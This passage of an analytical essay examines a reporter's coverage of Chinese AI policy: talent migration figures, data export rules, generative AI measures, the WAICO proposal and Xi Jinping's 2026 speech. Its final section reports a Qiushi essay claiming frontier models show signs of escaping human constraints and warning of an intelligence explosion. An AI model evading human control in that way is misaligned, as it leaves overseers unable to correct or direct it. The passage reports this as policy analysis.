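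Shen doesn't appear to have written about researchers moving between the two countries, but the South China Morning Post has published *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026), credited to the newspaper rather than a reporter. Its subjects range from a Nobel laureate to the creator of a plant identification app. They are a tiny selection, since 1,409 researchers across all the sciences returned to China in 2022 alone, up from 31 in 2004, according to *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (2026) from the Stanford Center on China’s Economy and Institutions.

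Sheehan and Zhuang revisited a sample of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a top AI conference. In 2019, 100 of them had first degrees from China and worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 of those 100 were still at American institutions, ten worked in China and three were elsewhere. The Financial Times reported in April 2026 that recruiters had counted more than 30 moves to China in a single year.

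The two findings measure different things, so they may not conflict. Sheehan and Zhuang followed a fixed group, so they can say what share of it left, but they miss anyone who arrived in the US after 2019 or never came. The recruiters' count can include newer people, but nobody can turn it into a rate without knowing how many people could have moved. Ten departures per 100 people over six years is about 1.7 a year. At that rate, a group of 1,800 researchers would produce about 30 moves a year, so the recruiters' count could reflect the same slow rate of departure from a larger group, or it could reflect a faster rate.

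Neither figure reflects how much one person can matter. A count of departures gives Yang Zhilin the same weight as the other nine who left, but Yang, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, founded Moonshot in 2023, and the company went on to build Kimi K3.

In the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang traced more than 10,000 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2025. They found that 41 per cent worked in China and 34 per cent in the US, compared with 27 and 46 per cent in 2022. Most of China's gain has come from people who studied there.

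Of every 100 authors in the 2025 sample, 57 had taken their first degree in China, and 69 per cent of those, about 39 people, worked there. They made up nearly all of the 41 authors working in China. In 2022, the equivalent figure was 26 out of 27. If Chinese graduates had stayed or returned at the 2022 rate of 57 per cent, the larger supply of graduates would have raised the 26 only to about 32. So roughly half of the increase comes from China producing more researchers, which is close to what Zhang was talking about, and the other half from a larger share of them working there.

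The same study reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the US "in 2025" and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures match the difference between where people in the sample studied and where they work now, so they cover whole careers rather than one year's migration. China educated 57 per cent of the sample and now employs 41 per cent, while the US educated 13 per cent and employs 34 per cent. The ratio of 30 to 1 in The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), which compares Chinese-educated researchers in the US with American-educated ones in China, also covers whole careers. China can lose on both measures and still have more elite researchers at home, because it educates so many.

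Conference papers are an imperfect guide to talent. Stan (2026) explains in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that researchers supply their own career histories to the database the study used. *China is winning the AI talent race* raises the more serious problem that Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion, while much of America's best talent works in secretive labs. The count could therefore miss many of the people who build the leading American models.

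DeepSeek's papers avoid part of this problem because they name the people who built a particular set of models. In a June 2026 study for the Hoover Institution, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart looked at the 356 researchers credited on its seven main papers. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145, or more than half, had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. DeepSeek has also drawn on returnees. The 80 researchers with some American experience were the most cited group, and most of them now work in China.

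## What Beijing says about developing and governing AI

Chinese labs build their models under Beijing's data and content rules, and Shen covered several of those rules as they came out. The stories are mostly about business: what companies must do, what it may cost them, and how the government hopes to use data for economic growth. In 2025 and 2026, China's leaders also proposed rules for the rest of the world. Other South China Morning Post reporters covered Xi Jinping's main speech on the subject.

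### Data rules

In 2021 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on sending data abroad, including to Hong Kong and Macau. Shen's *What China's strict new data export guidelines mean to international businesses* explained when a company would need the agency's approval. Every company that processed data gathered in China would have to review the risks of exporting it. Exporters would need a government review if they handled personal information on more than 1 million Chinese residents, or sensitive information, such as medical or biometric data, on more than 10,000 people. Companies would also need approval to export "important" data. That term had no clear official definition, so companies could not be sure whether they held such data.

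James Gong, a partner at the law firm Bird & Bird in Beijing, told Shen that the draft's scope was "bigger than expected". His concern, as a lawyer, was the cost to clients, and Shen presents the draft as domestic regulation that affects foreign business. The final rules took effect in September 2022. Feng reported in *China to implement strict new cross-border data transfer rules from September* that they kept the threshold of 1 million people and allowed the CAC to extend a review indefinitely. In March 2024 the regulator moderately relaxed the process after pleas from multinationals, according to Chambers' *China’s Most Recent Efforts to Rebalance Security and Economic Development Through Data*.

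Hu Xiao, who heads the CAC bureau that approves data exports, has written that the rules target no particular country or company, according to Geopolitechs' *China's head of top data security regulator*. The thresholds Shen described are consistent with this, since they depend on the data and not on the exporter's nationality. But multinationals have more reason than local firms to send data abroad, so a neutral rule can still affect mostly foreign companies.

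In December 2022, the South China Morning Post covered guidelines from the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet. An aggregator credits the story to Shen, which is weaker evidence than a byline. The guidelines called for national security reviews of data processing, data exports and foreign acquisitions that might affect national security. Alex Roberts, a lawyer at Linklaters in Shanghai, found the emphasis on reviews worrying but thought the guidelines referred to three existing kinds of review, in which case they added less than companies feared.

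The newspaper's story covered the domestic side of the policy but left out a more combative passage about foreign countries. Right after the clause on security reviews, the original document, *Opinions of the CCP Central Committee and the State Council* (2022), calls for export controls on some data under "the principle of reciprocity". It then directs officials to oppose "data hegemony" and respond to "long-arm jurisdiction", Beijing's usual term for American attempts to enforce US law abroad. The passage does not name the United States, but most Chinese officials would have understood the reference.

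*China unveils 3-year ‘data action plan’*, which carries Shen's byline, describes the new National Data Administration's plan for 2024 to 2026. The agency wanted China's data industry to grow by 20 per cent a year, or about 73 per cent over three years. It also wanted more than 300 "representative" uses of data by 2026 and much more data trading. Some of the data would be used to train China's own large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

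The National Data Administration's *Three-Year Action Plan for "Data Factor of Production ×"*, read here in translation, describes AI models for particular sectors and calls for industries including manufacturing, farming and healthcare to supply more data. This is closer to the "applications" that Chi Zhang praised at the June summit than to a race for the best general chatbot.

The opening of Shen's story relies entirely on the agency, even for its description of the problems, which are poor-quality data, weak circulation and untapped uses. The plan's stated purpose is economic growth, with no mention of the United States. Xinhua's *China sees accelerated growth in data value under three-year action plan* (2026) reported that Luan Jie, an official at the same agency, told a press conference on 11 June 2026, the day of the Shenzhen summit, that China had made significant progress. The agency's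 assessment of its own plan is weak evidence without a figure to compare with the 20 per cent target.

### One robotics plan, two explanations

Shen has no confirmed byline on China's December 2021 robotics plan, which aimed to make the country a global innovation hub for the industry by 2025. Coverage of the plan illustrates how much the framing of a Chinese policy can depend on the outlet. China Daily (2022) cited experts who linked the plan to an ageing population and the need to upgrade industry. Free Malaysia Today's *China lays out path to become robotics powerhouse by 2025* (2021) presented it as part of an effort to make high-tech manufacturing resilient to American sanctions.

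The target was for the robotics industry's income to grow by an average of 20 per cent a year. The industry took in more than 100 billion yuan in 2020, according to China Justice Observer's *China Unveils Five-Year Plan for Robotics Industry* (2022), so five years at that rate would bring it to about 250 billion. A shortage of workers or an expected loss of access to foreign machines could explain the target, and both may apply.

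The International Federation of Robotics, in *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026), put China's share of the world's annual industrial robot installations at 54 per cent. Buying and using robots is different from being an innovation hub, though, and the federation describes the next five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, as a pivot towards innovation. Arcesati, in *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, an analysis for the German think tank MERICS, expected planners to bet heavily on robots, humanoids and brain-computer interfaces, but warned that enthusiasm would not guarantee success.

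### Rules for chatbots

Shen discussed the draft rules for generative AI on a podcast in 2023, but Jane Cai wrote the newspaper's long article on the draft, *AI developers must ‘learn to dance with shackles on’*. Cai noted Beijing's focus on "socialist core values" and cited a Tsinghua University academic who divided the risks to China into technical, economic, social and political ones.

Seven government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued the final version, *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which was softer than the draft. An AFP report in The Star, *China’s new rules on AI-generated content* (2023), described the rules as watered down to keep China in the AI race while maintaining firm censorship.

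Shen's confirmed story on these rules is about Apple's app removals. 9to5Mac (2023), which relayed much of it, gave the regulation's goals as promoting "healthy content" and "adhering to core socialist values". Apple also told developers to get a licence, a more concrete requirement that came from the industry ministry under older rules. No critic of the policy appears in the opening paragraphs of Shen's story. Shen treats the removals as domestic regulation, even though an American company carried them out and the apps imitated an American product.

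### A cooperation organisation in Shanghai

On 26 July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) described its purpose as open, inclusive and equitable development and governance. According to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025), Li wanted an early global framework with broad consensus and offered "more Chinese solutions". The foreign ministry released an action plan for global AI governance online. w.media's *China proposes global AI governance and open source sharing* (2025) quoted Li as saying that all countries and companies should have equal rights to use AI.

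Three days earlier, the Trump administration had published its own plan, which called for expanding American AI exports to allies. Li did not name the United States, but Reuters concluded that China was positioning itself as an alternative to it.

Xi Jinping opened the same conference on 17 July 2026, appearing in person for the first time. Sylvia Ma, Coco Feng and Howard Liu covered the speech live in South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping says ‘one country’ cannot monopolise AI* (2026), and Hürriyet Daily News reported it under the headline *China’s Xi says no country should dominate AI*. The official text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), is gentler. In it, Xi compares AI development to music and asks for "a symphony of international cooperation" instead of one country playing alone. "Monopolise" and "dominate" are reasonable interpretations,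 but they make a line about cooperation sound like an accusation. Xi did not say which country he meant, and he mentioned the United States as the place where researchers first proposed the idea of AI.

By then Li's proposal had become the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement, according to *AI should not be a 'solo performance' but 'symphony of global collaboration'* (2026). That is about 15 per cent of the United Nations' membership.

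Xi also promised developing countries a total of 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years, an average of 1,000 a year. The article on the signatories describes these places as "5,000 research projects", which would be a far bigger commitment. Xi's other promises were cooperation centres with six regional and international groupings and access for 30 countries to a Chinese weather-warning system.

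### Whose national security

Ma (2026), writing with Howard Liu in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, noted that Xi also used the speech to ask countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Xi tells World AI Conference no single country should monopolise AI*, took the speech as a dig at American export controls, which Washington justifies on national security grounds.

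Beijing relies on the same concept. The 2022 guidelines called for security reviews of data exports and foreign acquisitions. New State Council rules took effect on 1 July 2026, 16 days before Xi spoke. They require companies to get authorisation to export restricted Chinese technology, services or related data, according to The Star's *China tightens investment rules after blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026). They also give the government a formal legal basis for undoing completed overseas deals. A month before publishing the rules, the government had ordered Meta to unwind its purchase of Manus, an AI start-up.

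Han Shen Lin of The Asia Group, a US consultancy, told The Financial Express that the rules amounted to a "full retaliatory toolkit" against American entities that help screen investment in China. Beijing could answer that it was responding to controls Washington imposed first. Even so, Xi seems in his appeal to be objecting to where other governments draw the line on national security restrictions, rather than to such restrictions in general.

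### Shared rules or influence over them

Chen Shangwen and Gu Yekai (2026) view China's motives favourably. In *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, published in the state-run Global Times, they wrote that China was working to spread the benefits of AI and make the limits on safety clear. Part of their evidence is that anyone can download Kimi K3. But Moonshot had commercial reasons for releasing the model, so its openness is weak evidence of what the Chinese government wants from international rules.

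Nigel Cory (2026), who has written widely on digital trade, took the opposite view in testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. He called China's data policy a "sustained, state-directed campaign" to control a basic input of the digital economy, pursued abroad by setting norms and building institutions. Cory was discussing data governance, but his argument extends fairly easily to WAICO, an institution in Shanghai that China proposed. AsiaOne's *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* (2026) likewise described the speech as a challenge to American influence over the rules.

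The Chinese government has more or less confirmed that it wants influence. In its 2022 guidelines, it tells officials to take a deep part in writing international digital rules and lists "new national competitive advantages" as one of the aims. Most large countries want the same, and a government can seek influence over rules that it also expects to follow. The disagreement is about whether China would accept a rule that went against its interests. Xi's offers in July don't test that, because training places and weather warnings don't restrict any Chinese developer. A WAICO safety standard that delayed a Chinese model's release would be much better evidence for Chen and Gu's view.

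Xi's phrase "new historical injustice" may have as much to do with China's past as with the developing world. *Xi Jinping warns of 'new historical injustice' in AI* (CNA, 2026) cites analysts who say it draws on a long-standing domestic story about the consequences of falling behind in earlier technological revolutions. A government that believes this story will want rules that guarantee access to AI and will be wary of any that might slow its progress.

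### Loss of control

Xi also said in July that AI must remain "always under human control", and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. Such standards could cover how a lab trains and tests a model, whereas the 2023 measures dealt with services that generate content. But the agency's promise to speed up legislation leaves open what the law will require.

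The same month, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*. The essay does not bind any lab, but publishing it in a journal so close to the leadership makes the subject safer for officials to raise.

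The opening paragraphs of Shen's confirmed articles contain none of this language. The dangers they describe are personal data leaving the country, illegal content in apps and, in June 2026, overpriced shares. This is partly because the articles all came out before Xi's speech and the Qiushi essay. Shen's beat is another reason, because companies deciding whether to export customer records or buy a cheaper model have more immediate concerns than human survival. Shen's early surveillance stories do deal with harm to ordinary people, but that harm comes from leaked data.
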